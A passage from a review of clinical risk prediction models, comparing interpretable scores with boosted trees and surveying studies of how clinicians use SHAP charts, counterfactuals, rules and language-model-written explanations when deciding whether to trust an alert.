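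LogitBoost is a boosting method. The first two rows come from Caruana and colleagues. On the pneumonia data, their additive model also did about as well as the neural networks of the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02. These results support Rudin's argument.

The AutoScore result is less favorable. At thresholds that wrongly flagged about 5% of survivors, the random forest flagged 34% of the patients who died and AutoScore flagged 29%. Much of this gap probably comes from AutoScore using fewer inputs. The forest used all 24, and when Xie and colleagues restricted a forest to AutoScore's nine, its AUROC was only 0.785. AutoScore's predicted risks also matched the actual death rates better than either forest's.

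Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, extended FasterRisk and tested it on data from other hospitals. A scorecard with 15 variables had an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.844 for SAPS II, an established intensive-care score with 17. A 40-variable version reached 0.864, slightly below the 0.873 of APACHE IVa, which uses 142. In a separate comparison on the original data, random forests still had the highest AUROC, but they used about a million parameters, while the scorecards used at most 82. An explainable boosting machine, which counts as a readable model, was about as complex as boosted trees, with around a thousand parameters, so models that count as readable can differ a lot in how easy they are to read.

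Newer studies have found similar results. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.983 for a readable sepsis model with 98 variables and 0.985 for boosted trees. A ward should expect far lower figures, because the 3,940 patients were all in intensive care, about half had sepsis, and only patients with a full set of hourly measurements were included. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) found that boosted trees predicted falls better than a readable score, which was substantially better than the score already in use.

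*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) converts complex models into nomograms, charts from which a clinician can read off and add up each factor's contribution. The chart then replaces the original model. Rudin's argument leads to the same conclusion, that a hospital can use a readable copy if it is good enough. Readability does not help much, however, when the data contain little information about the outcome. In the same study, an explainable boosting machine had an AUROC of only 0.647 on 9,255 heart transplant patients.

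### NEWS against two commercial models

The largest comparison on hospital wards is by Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. They applied six scores to 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The scores included the original NEWS, which performed about as well as NEWS2, and two commercial products, eCART (which uses boosted trees) and the Epic Deterioration Index. For a fair comparison, Edelson and colleagues set the products' thresholds to give about the same sensitivity as a NEWS of 5.

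| | AUROC | PPV of a single score | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 121,471 | 13,685 |

eCART would have triggered alerts for 41,540 fewer patient stays than NEWS, while missing only 66 more deteriorations. Over the study period, that is three or four fewer patients per campus per day. This is a substantial benefit for nurses with alert fatigue, and it's the best evidence here for accepting a model that staff cannot read. At this threshold, NEWS gave a longer median warning, 31 hours compared with 22 for eCART. At a higher threshold, matched to a NEWS of 7, eCART flagged 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS, with fewer alerts and a longer warning.

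The comparison does not show how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable, because the models used different data. Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead partly to boosted trees and partly to dozens of extra inputs, especially trends. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs, the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, are in none of the other scores. An additive model could also use these inputs and might close much of the gap, but the study did not include such a model.

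The Epic index was less accurate than a score that a nurse can add up by hand, and hospitals can't inspect it because Epic has not published its structure, parameters or training procedure, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. Rudin counts secret models as black boxes too, even simple ones.

These rankings call for caution. The study's listed affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART. The Epic scores were also in use during the study, so staff may have prevented some of the deteriorations they predicted, whereas the researchers calculated the eCART and NEWS scores afterward. That is less of a concern because the results were similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts. In two earlier studies at other hospitals, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS.

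Edelson, Caruana, Xie, Zhu and their colleagues compared models on past records. None measured whether clinicians make better decisions, or overrule more wrong predictions, with a readable model than with an explained complex one. A fair test would give clinicians the same patients and equally accurate predictions with both models, including some wrong predictions. Otherwise, a better result for eCART with a SHAP list could be due to its more accurate predictions.

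### Editing a term before deployment

A readable model can be just as confounded as a complex one. The additive pneumonia model learned the same misleading asthma pattern as the older models, and the 15-variable scorecard from Zhu and colleagues adds 9 points for being on a ventilator. But including a treatment can make a score more accurate. NEWS2, for example, adds 2 points for extra oxygen because a saturation of 96% is more worrying in a patient who needs oxygen to reach it.

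The advantage of a readable model is that a reviewer can find a bad term once and correct it for every patient before the hospital turns the model on. An additive model shows the effect of asthma in its own graph and in any pair graphs that include it. Because each graph averages zero, a reviewer can delete one without shifting the predictions overall. Developers can also set limits before training. Zhu and colleagues let them restrict the range of each weight, so a hospital could require that asthma never subtract points. Developers can also require the risk to rise steadily with a measurement such as bilirubin, and this kind of constraint improved accuracy on data from other hospitals.

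A reviewer who plotted a complex model's SHAP values for asthma across thousands of patients would probably see that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Rudin accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed an X-ray model that relied on the word "portable", which showed what equipment the hospital had used. Correcting the effect of asthma is harder than finding it, because boosted trees may use asthma at hundreds of branches, in combination with other features, so there is no single number to change.

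The graphs can also reveal errors in the data. In the pneumonia model, the graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded values in that range, because the dataset stored every normal heart rate as zero. If a hospital had connected the model to live records, a patient with a pulse of 72 would have had a value absent from the training data. A bedside list would be unlikely to reveal this error, since a normal pulse rarely appears among the top factors.

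This kind of review takes time and depends on the reviewer recognizing what is wrong. At one minute per term, reviewing the readmission model would take 74 hours. A graph showing that a blood culture order raises the risk of sepsis would look sensible, so the reviewer would have to ask whether the order adds anything the clinician doesn't already know. Removing the order from the model and retraining it would change the graphs of related features, such as lactate, so someone would have to review those again.

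## What do clinicians say they need from an explanation?

Because tests on past records cannot show which display clinicians would find useful, researchers in six interview and focus-group studies asked a total of 92 doctors, nurses and other clinicians what they would want to see beside a risk score. Clinicians in every study wanted to know which factors drove the score. But a list of contributing factors leaves out much of what they asked for, such as the measurements themselves and evidence that the model works in hospitals like theirs.

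### What researchers showed them

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked six intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and four emergency clinicians to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who looked well. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, held three focus groups with 21 nurses and physicians from a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. The participants critiqued five mock-ups of a SHAP display for a model that predicts death in the hospital.

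In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), Silvestri and colleagues gave 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania two written cases of possible sepsis with simulated charts, then asked them what a future sepsis alert should contain. Six of the clinicians were bedside nurses and nine were prescribers (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants).

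In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany compared three explanations of one heart failure prediction: a SHAP chart, a table of changes in laboratory values that would lower the predicted risk, and a rule with two conditions. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, although the format clinicians prefer may not be the one that leads to better decisions.

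Only Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, spoke to clinicians about a score they were using. The eight nurses and nine prescribers worked at two Mass General Brigham hospitals and had used the score, CONCERN, for one to six months. CONCERN shows a patient's risk of deterioration as a green, yellow or red circle. Clicking on the circle opens a dashboard with five groups of factors and the weight of each.

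### Two lists for one correct alert

In the sixth study, *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked how clinicians respond when two explanations conflict. The scenarios came from the Queensland deterioration research, in which Brankovic and colleagues had found that methods agreed little beyond the top factor. Brankovic also co-wrote the sixth study.

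Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. Half had more than 20 years of experience. Eleven had used decision-support software, none of it AI-driven, and the other three worked with paper charts.

Each participant saw a mock-up of the tool with data from two real patients. It showed each patient's vital signs from the past 24 hours and the three factors that contributed most to the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. The model had correctly predicted that both patients would deteriorate. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second method's list did not include that sign. For the other patient, both lists included the sign but ranked it differently.

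The conflict did not concern the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. Most saw the list as a reason to examine the patient, whichever factors it named. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great," because finding the cause is the staff's job. A senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. The table lists some of the main points and how many of the 14 participants raised each one.

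| Point | Participants |
|---|---|
| An explanation should prompt a review of the patient, alongside other information | 12 |
| Agreement with the clinician's own reasoning builds trust | 12 |
| Trust grows with repeated use and accurate predictions | 11 |
| The display should show useful data, such as trends in vital signs | 10 |
| Explanations should be simple, short and optional | 7 |
| An accurate prediction matters more than an accurate explanation | 6 |
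| Different explanations can lead to the same decision | 3 |
| Ambiguous factors can cause confusion | 3 |

A low count means only that few participants raised a point, not that the rest disagreed with it. The study's table doesn't count how many were untroubled by conflicting lists, so that finding rests on the researchers' reading of the interviews. Some comments also count against it. The senior doctor who was relaxed about conflicting lists also said that information out of context could be "sufficient to make me less certain." A neonatal doctor preferred the second method because it fit "my ground truth." Rahman and colleagues don't link this remark to a scenario, but if the doctor meant the first patient, the preferred list was the one that missed the crucial vital sign.

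The bigger problem is the condition that the alert be accurate. Clinicians at the bedside don't yet know whether it is, and the list is supposed to help them find out. A clinician who examines the patient will probably do the right thing with either list if the alert is correct, but if it is false, one list might help reveal the error while the other makes the alert look convincing. Rahman and colleagues showed only correct predictions, and recommend that future studies include plausible predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

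Participants also expected senior clinicians to need explanations less than junior ones, and everyone to need them less after seeing the tool perform well. The second expectation is a guess about long-term use, and the participants had never used such a tool and saw this one for less than an hour. They may well be right, but that is somewhat worrying, because a model that can be wrong about a patient in its first week can be wrong just as easily in its third year, when staff may have stopped reading the factors.

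### The value and its trend

Clinicians most consistently asked for the patient's own data. One factor in the Pittsburgh mock-ups read "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning creatinine had risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. Participants wanted to see the size of the rise, the current value and the lowest value. They often used the graphs of raw results to investigate values that might be outliers or errors, so these graphs are more directly useful for checking a score than the attributions alone.

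In Pennsylvania, a nurse wanted to know how new an abnormality was, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant complained about having to scroll through the record to see earlier white cell counts. A German cardiologist said a steep rise can matter more than any single value. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of kidney and obstetric staff, a resident said that seeing hemoglobin drop on a trend chart helped link the drop quickly to events such as bleeding. Such a chart might have helped the nurse caring for the woman with the hip repair, but only if it covered more than the top factors.

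Clinicians also wanted to see how the risk score had changed over time. The Pittsburgh groups thought that a patient whose risk had been high for days might be less worrying than one whose risk was lower but had just gone up. One of the German cardiologists said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

### Normal for whom?

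A German heart failure nurse said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. The Pittsburgh participants wanted ranges suited to the child's age or the individual patient. They also asked Barda and colleagues to display the baseline risk more prominently, since a 40% risk of death is more alarming if the usual risk is 2%. A nurse who used CONCERN said that a fast pulse, though generally abnormal, can be normal for a heart transplant patient.

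Normal ranges are easy to add, but they describe healthy people and can seem to contradict the attributions. On the Sepsis ImmunoScore's sample screen, for example, a slightly high white cell count lowered the score. A display that shows both normal ranges and attributions needs to label clearly what each one compares the patient with, or a clinician may think a correct attribution is an error.

### Agreement with their own judgment

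Clinicians in several studies trusted a score more when it matched their own impression. Users of CONCERN mostly judged its accuracy this way, and one nurse said that seeing a green circle for a patient she was worried about could reduce her trust. If clinicians applied only this standard, they would most trust a score that always agreed with them and so gave them no new information. However, four of the Australian participants said that a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it.

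Clinicians can compare the factors with what they know, which can help them discount a bad prediction. The Pittsburgh participants said a high predicted risk of death would concern them less if it came from a low Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness, in a child who was sedated and paralyzed, because the drugs would explain the score. A physician recalled a yellow CONCERN circle that seemed wrong because staff had been documenting a lot for reasons unrelated to deterioration.

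In both cases, the clinician knew something that made the factor irrelevant. The same comparison would not have helped much with the bleeding patient, because all of that patient's factors looked right.

### A next step, and proof that the score works

Many participants wanted the alert to lead to an action. A prescriber in Pennsylvania described clicking past sepsis warnings that showed "a bunch of vital signs" and gave no reason to change the treatment plan. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that even an important factor such as age isn't worth highlighting if staff would do the same for patients of any age. One physician who used CONCERN wanted an if-then rule for each score, while others were content with a prompt to look at the chart or visit the patient. A senior Australian doctor would trust the tool on which patients to see first, but not on which drug to give.

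Clinicians who asked for evidence wanted it for the model as a whole. Participants in the study by Schwartz and colleagues mentioned both peer-reviewed research and stories from colleagues who had caught a deteriorating patient early. One physician wanted to know whether the training data came only from intensive care, in which case the score might not apply to other wards. An Australian doctor would trust a tool sooner if it had outperformed clinicians in a similar hospital with similar electronic systems. A list of factors cannot provide this evidence. A hospital could meet much of this need by publishing the positive predictive value and sensitivity that its alerts achieve on its own wards.

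### Where staff differ

In Pittsburgh, nurses preferred simple, fixed displays that grouped the factors by type of assessment, and wanted information to help them intervene or justify calling a physician. Physicians preferred interactive displays and wanted help deciding which patients to see first. But all the nurses attended the same session, so one or two persuasive speakers could have shaped the group's opinion. The nurses interviewed by Silvestri and colleagues also hoped an alert would help them speak up for patients, while the prescribers wanted past antibiotics, culture results and immune status to help them choose a treatment.

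Nurses and prescribers gave largely similar answers about CONCERN, but only nurses asked whether they were documenting "correctly" for the score. The score is based on nursing records, including what nurses write and how often they chart vital signs, because nurses document differently when a patient worries them. Some nurses said they had changed or would change what they wrote so that the score matched their impression. Another said she could cite a red circle as evidence that a patient needed intervention. A physician who accepts that as a second opinion may be counting the nurse's concern twice, much as a doctor would by treating his own blood culture order as a sign of sepsis.

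The evidence on seniority is weaker. Rahman and colleagues' participants expected junior staff to benefit most from explanations, but only two of the 14 mentioned experience when discussing who needs them. In the study of kidney and obstetric staff, the average rating of the tool's usefulness was 85 among seven junior clinicians and 76 among nine senior clinicians. Individual ratings varied so much that this gap could easily be due to chance. If junior staff do rely more on explanations, they may also be less able to recognize a misleading one.

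### Why stated needs are weak evidence

All six samples were small, and several teams recruited through professional contacts. Most of the people interviewed in Toronto already knew about machine learning in medicine or took part in research on it. The Pennsylvania participants all had less than ten years of hospital experience. The 75 participants outside the CONCERN study were responding to imagined tools or mock-ups and had no other patients waiting.

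The questions may also have encouraged people to ask for explanations. The Toronto interview guide includes questions about whether clinicians would find it helpful to see the measurements that most influenced the model and, later, whether the top measurements are useful. Most people would probably say yes. None of the 17 participants in the CONCERN interviews asked unprompted for a measure of the score's accuracy, but when the interviewer suggested one, they said it would help. They also knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have made their answers more polite.

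Participants can also value a display for information it doesn't contain. When the German interviewers asked what each explanation showed about the prediction's reliability, nine of the 15 participants responded favorably about the SHAP chart. However, the chart would look just as orderly if the prediction were wrong.

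## Does the form of the explanation change what clinicians decide?

A hospital can show a prediction alone, or add a SHAP chart, a rule or a few sentences of clinical reasoning. When researchers gave doctors advice in several formats, the doctors shifted their decisions toward the advice most when it came with a clinical explanation. This helps only if the advice is right. Most studies that compare formats measure acceptance, trust or preference without checking whether the final decision was correct, so they can't show whether a format improves decisions.

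### How far doctors move toward the advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. The doctors read short written cases, made a decision, saw the software's advice and decided again. The advice came in three formats, with six cases for each: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation.

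The measure of acceptance was the weight of advice, usually defined as:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{first decision}}$$

A doctor who plans to order two units of blood, sees advice to order four and then orders three has a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The averages by seniority were:

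| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The fellows' differences could be due to chance, and so could those among doctors in surgical departments (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58). Faculty changed the most, although the clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed expected senior staff to need explanations least. The third format added text to the second, so its advantage might come from the clinical wording or from giving doctors more reasons to agree.

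It is unclear from the study's abstract whether any of the advice was wrong. The weight of advice cannot show this either, because its formula does not include the correct order. Suppose a faculty doctor plans two units, the software advises four, and the doctor shifts toward the advice by the average amount. The final order would be about 2.7 units with the result alone and 3.5 with the full explanation. This rise in acceptance would be the same whatever the patient needs, but the explanation would reduce the error from 1.3 units to 0.5 if the patient needs four units and increase it from 0.7 to 1.5 if the patient needs two.

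For yes-or-no decisions, it is easy to work out when more acceptance helps. If a doctor and a model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the model is right in a share p of these disagreements, and doctors switch to its answer in a share a of them, whether or not it is right. The share of disagreements that end in a correct decision is then:

$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

Raising the acceptance rate a helps only if p, the share of disagreements in which the model is right, is more than one half. If the model is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, raising acceptance from 50% to 70% increases the number of correct decisions from 50 to 54. If it is right in only 40, the number falls from 50 to 46. The model's overall accuracy does not show which case applies, because the doctor may have made many of the same correct predictions without it.

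A format that helped doctors tell good advice from bad would do much better. If the model were right in 60 of 100 disagreements, and doctors accepted 70% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 70 of the 100 decisions would be correct. To detect this, a study has to report separately how often doctors accept right and wrong advice.

### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules

A list of attributions is one of several ways to explain a score. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed version of the patient's data that would move the prediction across a threshold. A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same, almost regardless of the other inputs.

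Suppose the earlier two-sign sepsis model has an alert threshold of 12%, and a patient has both signs. Her risk would be 10% with a normal lactate, which would remove the alert, but 15% with a normal heart rate, which would not. The counterfactual is "lactate normal", and the rule is "if lactate is high, then alert". A nurse who suspects a laboratory error can see from either one that the alert depends on the lactate result, which she could not see from the SHAP values alone. However, neither a counterfactual nor an attribution is a treatment plan.

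Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared attributions, counterfactuals and rules in a study of 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. They trained a neural network to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, then generated the attributions with Integrated Gradients, the counterfactuals with CoMTE and the rules with Anchors. CoMTE replaced as few of the patient's features as possible with those of other patients until the score fell below the 95th percentile of risk. Anchors searched for conditions that kept the score above that level when other values changed. One rule required a lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and any extra oxygen.

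For each of five cases, participants looked at a table of the patient's data and ranked the five features that best indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations in random order and could revise the ranking after each one. The ratings below run from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
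| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features re-ranked per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, but the differences were small. When participants rated each format again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

The re-ranking is the more interesting measure because it records what participants did. On average, they changed the rank of 0.68 features per explanation, so they changed nothing after at least 32% of the explanations. The form already contained their previous ranking, so leaving it unchanged was easiest. The comparison also favored attributions, which showed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for counterfactuals and 3.8 conditions for rules. Attributions show features with importance scores,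 which is very close to the ranking that participants had to produce.

Brown and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve decisions by highlighting important features, and warn that they can make decisions worse when the prediction is wrong, but their experiment tests neither claim. Participants made no treatment decisions, and the team had altered all five cases to raise the predicted risk and had a doctor confirm that they looked high-risk. The experiment also doesn't separate good influence from bad, so it would count an explanation as influential even if it led someone to rank breathing rate above a more important sign.

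They advise showing attributions first and offering the other formats as a supplement. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see more than one type of explanation together, and 30 preferred a short list of top features to a full one. A counterfactual seems the most useful addition for checking a suspicious value, even though it produced the least re-ranking.

### Ratings of different charts

The choice of chart also affects ratings. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, a trade report, describes a study of a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will soon need a breathing tube. The model used ten medical variables over seven hours, so a full display shows 70 values. In an online survey, 206 clinicians compared three SHAP displays: a force plot over time (in which factors push the score up or down), a bar chart over time, and a heatmap that combined two kinds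 of information.

Clinicians rated the heatmap highest for usefulness and ease of use, although it was less clear to them at first. With the other two charts, they had to combine separate pieces of information in their heads. The result is consistent with interviews in which clinicians say they want to see trends. The survey also included factual questions to check that participants understood the charts, which is better than asking only for opinions.

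Preferences also vary between tasks. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, reports that clinicians in the largest user study it covered strongly preferred counterfactuals to the attribution methods LIME and relevance propagation. Brown and colleagues found a preference for attributions over counterfactuals, but they used different attribution methods and health records instead of images.

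Clinicians' ratings of explanations also don't reliably predict how much the explanations influence them. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. In the blood-ordering study, however, ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance. A hospital that chose its display by survey therefore might or might not get the most persuasive format, and it wouldn't know either way whether the format improved decisions.

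### Agreement when half the predictions are wrong

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real patients with COVID-19. A model had predicted whether each patient should go to the hospital or home. Five of the ten predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew some would be. For each patient, they saw three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree from a tool called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, which is a readable model of how the variables depend on each other.

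SHAP was the favorite, chosen in 72% of the infectious-disease specialists' reviews and 44% of the emergency doctors'. Some emergency doctors liked the decision tree, and one said it resembled the flowcharts they already think with. Two clinicians who talked aloud as they worked each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort might encourage critical thinking and reduce over-reliance, but they did not test this.

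The clinicians agreed with the model in 86 of the 100 reviews. Only 50 reviews involved a correct prediction, so the clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%). The two who talked aloud each agreed with nine of the ten predictions they reviewed, so each accepted at least four of the five wrong ones. The two who had expressed skepticism about AI also agreed 90% of the time. The three who were familiar with AI agreed less often, in 70% to 80% of cases.

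These figures are alarming, but they don't show that the explanations caused the agreement. No group saw the predictions without explanations, and nobody recorded a decision before seeing the model's prediction. The correct predictions always came first, which could have built trust before the errors began. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may itself have been debatable. The think-aloud interviews suggested that the wrongly predicted cases were harder and probably borderline.

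The study also cannot show whether one format leads to fewer errors than another, because clinicians stated their agreement only once, after seeing all three. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record decisions before and after each explanation.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a risk score and its contributing factors into prose. Clinicians tend to like these explanations, even when the text has little connection to how the risk model calculated the score.

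In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, about a model that reads intensive-care admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in the hospital. They compared four kinds of explanation: words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted according to the model's attention weights (numbers inside the network that govern how it combines words), similar past patients, and reasons for and against the prediction written by the language model GPT-4. Fifteen participants preferred GPT-4's reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 complained that the highlighted words, such as "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome.

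GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome, but no information about how the model had reached its prediction, so its reasons were a plausible case for why such a patient might die or survive. The attention highlights were the only explanation taken directly from inside the model. Attention weights are a disputed guide to what affects a prediction, but clinicians ought to know if a model really does rely on the word "of". Hou and Wang also removed obviously incorrect or irrelevant content before the survey, so participants had little chance to show whether they could spot a bad explanation.

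*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compared a language model's explanations with SHAP values for the model that made the predictions. The explanations usually got the direction of risk right but matched the SHAP values only modestly. Splitting the work into steps made the explanations more readable and improved their use of guidelines, but did not reliably recover the factors that drove the prediction. The comparison included only 14 cases, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

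One remedy is to give the language model the SHAP values. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on intensive-care patients from their data alone or with the predicted risk and SHAP values added. Another language model, whose scores closely matched those of six clinicians, graded the reports out of 100. The additions raised the average score from 68.4 to 69.8 with a simple prompt, from 72.3 to 77.6 with a detailed one, and from 88.6 to 89.8 with a five-turn conversation. The choice of prompt affected the scores far more than these additions did. A language model can evidently write a highly rated report without information about what drove the prediction, so a high rating is weak evidence that the reasons in the report are the risk model's.

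Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, combined SHAP values with clinical notes and medical reference material to explain predicted deaths from heart failure. A second language model scored the resulting prose at 0.807 out of 1, compared with 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. The prose scored much higher for usefulness and for making sense of the case, but almost the same for faithfulness (0.761 against 0.753). Despite strict instructions, the writing model added information that was not in its sources. A smaller model sometimes wrongly reported that patients were receiving dobutamine or dopamine, which support the heart and blood pressure. Stronger models would probably make fewer such errors, but a nurse would still need to see the underlying values to catch them.

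Generated explanations can be checked against patient records. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), a medical student and a graduate student compared 100 explanations with the records and SHAP values, and each judged 99 accurate. An explanation could pass this check even if the prediction was wrong. About 30% of the patients the model flagged did not return to the emergency department within 30 days, and it missed about two-thirds of all patients who did return.

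Two tests measured whether clinicians' answers were correct. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (2024), a language model summarized evidence from a patient's notes, and an additive model used those summaries to make its prediction. The evidence was therefore part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterward. Seeing it sometimes changed a clinician's mind, which raised sensitivity but lowered positive predictive value. A display that only made clinicians more willing to answer yes would have the same effect.

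In the other test, reported by Digital Health Insights, physicians were not significantly more accurate with explanations from a language model than with the AI prediction alone, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This could help patients if physicians who are unsure order another test or ask a colleague.

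## Do the listed factors help clinicians catch a wrong prediction?

A list of factors can help a clinician catch a wrong prediction only if the cause of the error appears on the list and the clinician recognizes it. Many errors don't show up on the list. Experiments have so far found little evidence that explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, and some evidence that explanations make bad advice more convincing. Most of this research is about treatment or diagnosis, so it applies only loosely to risk scores.

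### Which errors a list can reveal

A list is best suited to revealing a wrong or outdated input. Suppose a nurse types a breathing rate of 42 instead of 24, and this one entry sets off a sepsis alert. Breathing rate will usually be at or near the top of the list because the entry raised the score so much. If the display shows only "breathing rate: +9", a nurse can't tell the typo from truly fast breathing, but "42 breaths per minute at 2:05 p.m." gives the nurse a number to compare with the patient. The time is just as important for old results, because it can show a doctor that an alarming lactate of 4.1 was measured before yesterday's operation.

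Typing errors that lower the score are harder to catch. If a patient is taking 42 breaths a minute but the nurse types 24, breathing rate contributes less to the score and may drop off the list.

Information that the model doesn't have can't appear in the list of factors. A nurse could discover that the woman with the hip repair was bleeding by examining her thigh or looking up her hemoglobin, but not by reading the list more carefully.

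Clinicians can spot treatment confounding only if they see the factors that lower the risk and ask why they do. Most doctors treating pneumonia would be puzzled to see asthma listed as lowering the risk, and some might guess that the model had learned from asthma patients who got intensive care. A display of the top reasons for a high score would leave asthma out. Clinicians rarely ask the same question about confounded factors that raise the risk, such as a blood culture order.

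A list of factors is least likely to reveal that a hospital is using the model on the wrong population. Suppose a hospital moves its sepsis model to a ward where sepsis is a fifth as common. A patient with the same measurements gets the same score, and the same attributions if the software keeps its old reference patients, but the share of alerts that are correct could fall from 27% to 7%, as in the earlier example. The clinician gets a hint only if a value is clearly outside the range of the training data, such as an age of 9 in a model for adults.

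### When no alert appears

When the model misses a patient, there is usually no alert, so clinicians have no list of factors to read. A hospital could instead show the score and its factors for every patient. A nurse worried about someone with a low score could then see which measurements kept it low, and might notice that one was old or wrong.

Showing no prediction can also affect decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied treatment decisions for acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. Withholding those predictions undid part of the damage, but clinicians then became more likely to undertreat patients who needed treatment. This happened only among clinicians who had never used AI in practice. The absence of a sepsis alert might reassure staff in the same way, although a busy nurse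 may not be thinking about the model at all.

### The nearest thing to a test on a risk score

No experiment appears to have shown clinicians a mix of right and wrong predictions from a sepsis, deterioration, readmission or hospital mortality score and compared how many wrong ones they caught with and without a list of factors. A few studies come close. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* that a predicted risk of death improved clinicians' prognoses, but they left explanations for future work. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of sepsis predictions in which physicians rated their agreement before seeing the explanation, so those ratings don't measure its effect. In *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic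 stem cell transplantation*, one very experienced physician reviewed 20 patients' scores and explanations, including false alarms and missed deaths. The physician found many of the rises in risk plausible, but a review by one person with no comparison can't show whether the explanations exposed any errors.

The closest test is in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023). It used CORONET, an online tool that scores patients with both cancer and COVID-19 from 0 to 3 for severity and recommends discharge for scores below 1. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other professionals decided whether to admit ten invented patients. They saw the score and recommendation for every patient, and for the last five they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot of earlier patients' scores and actual outcomes.

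One recommendation in each half was wrong. CORONET advised discharging a patient who needed admission for a complication of chemotherapy, which the tool doesn't consider. Eight of the 23 participants (35%) overrode the wrong recommendation that came without an explanation, and 12 (52%) overrode the one with an explanation. When the tool was right, about 88% of decisions were correct.

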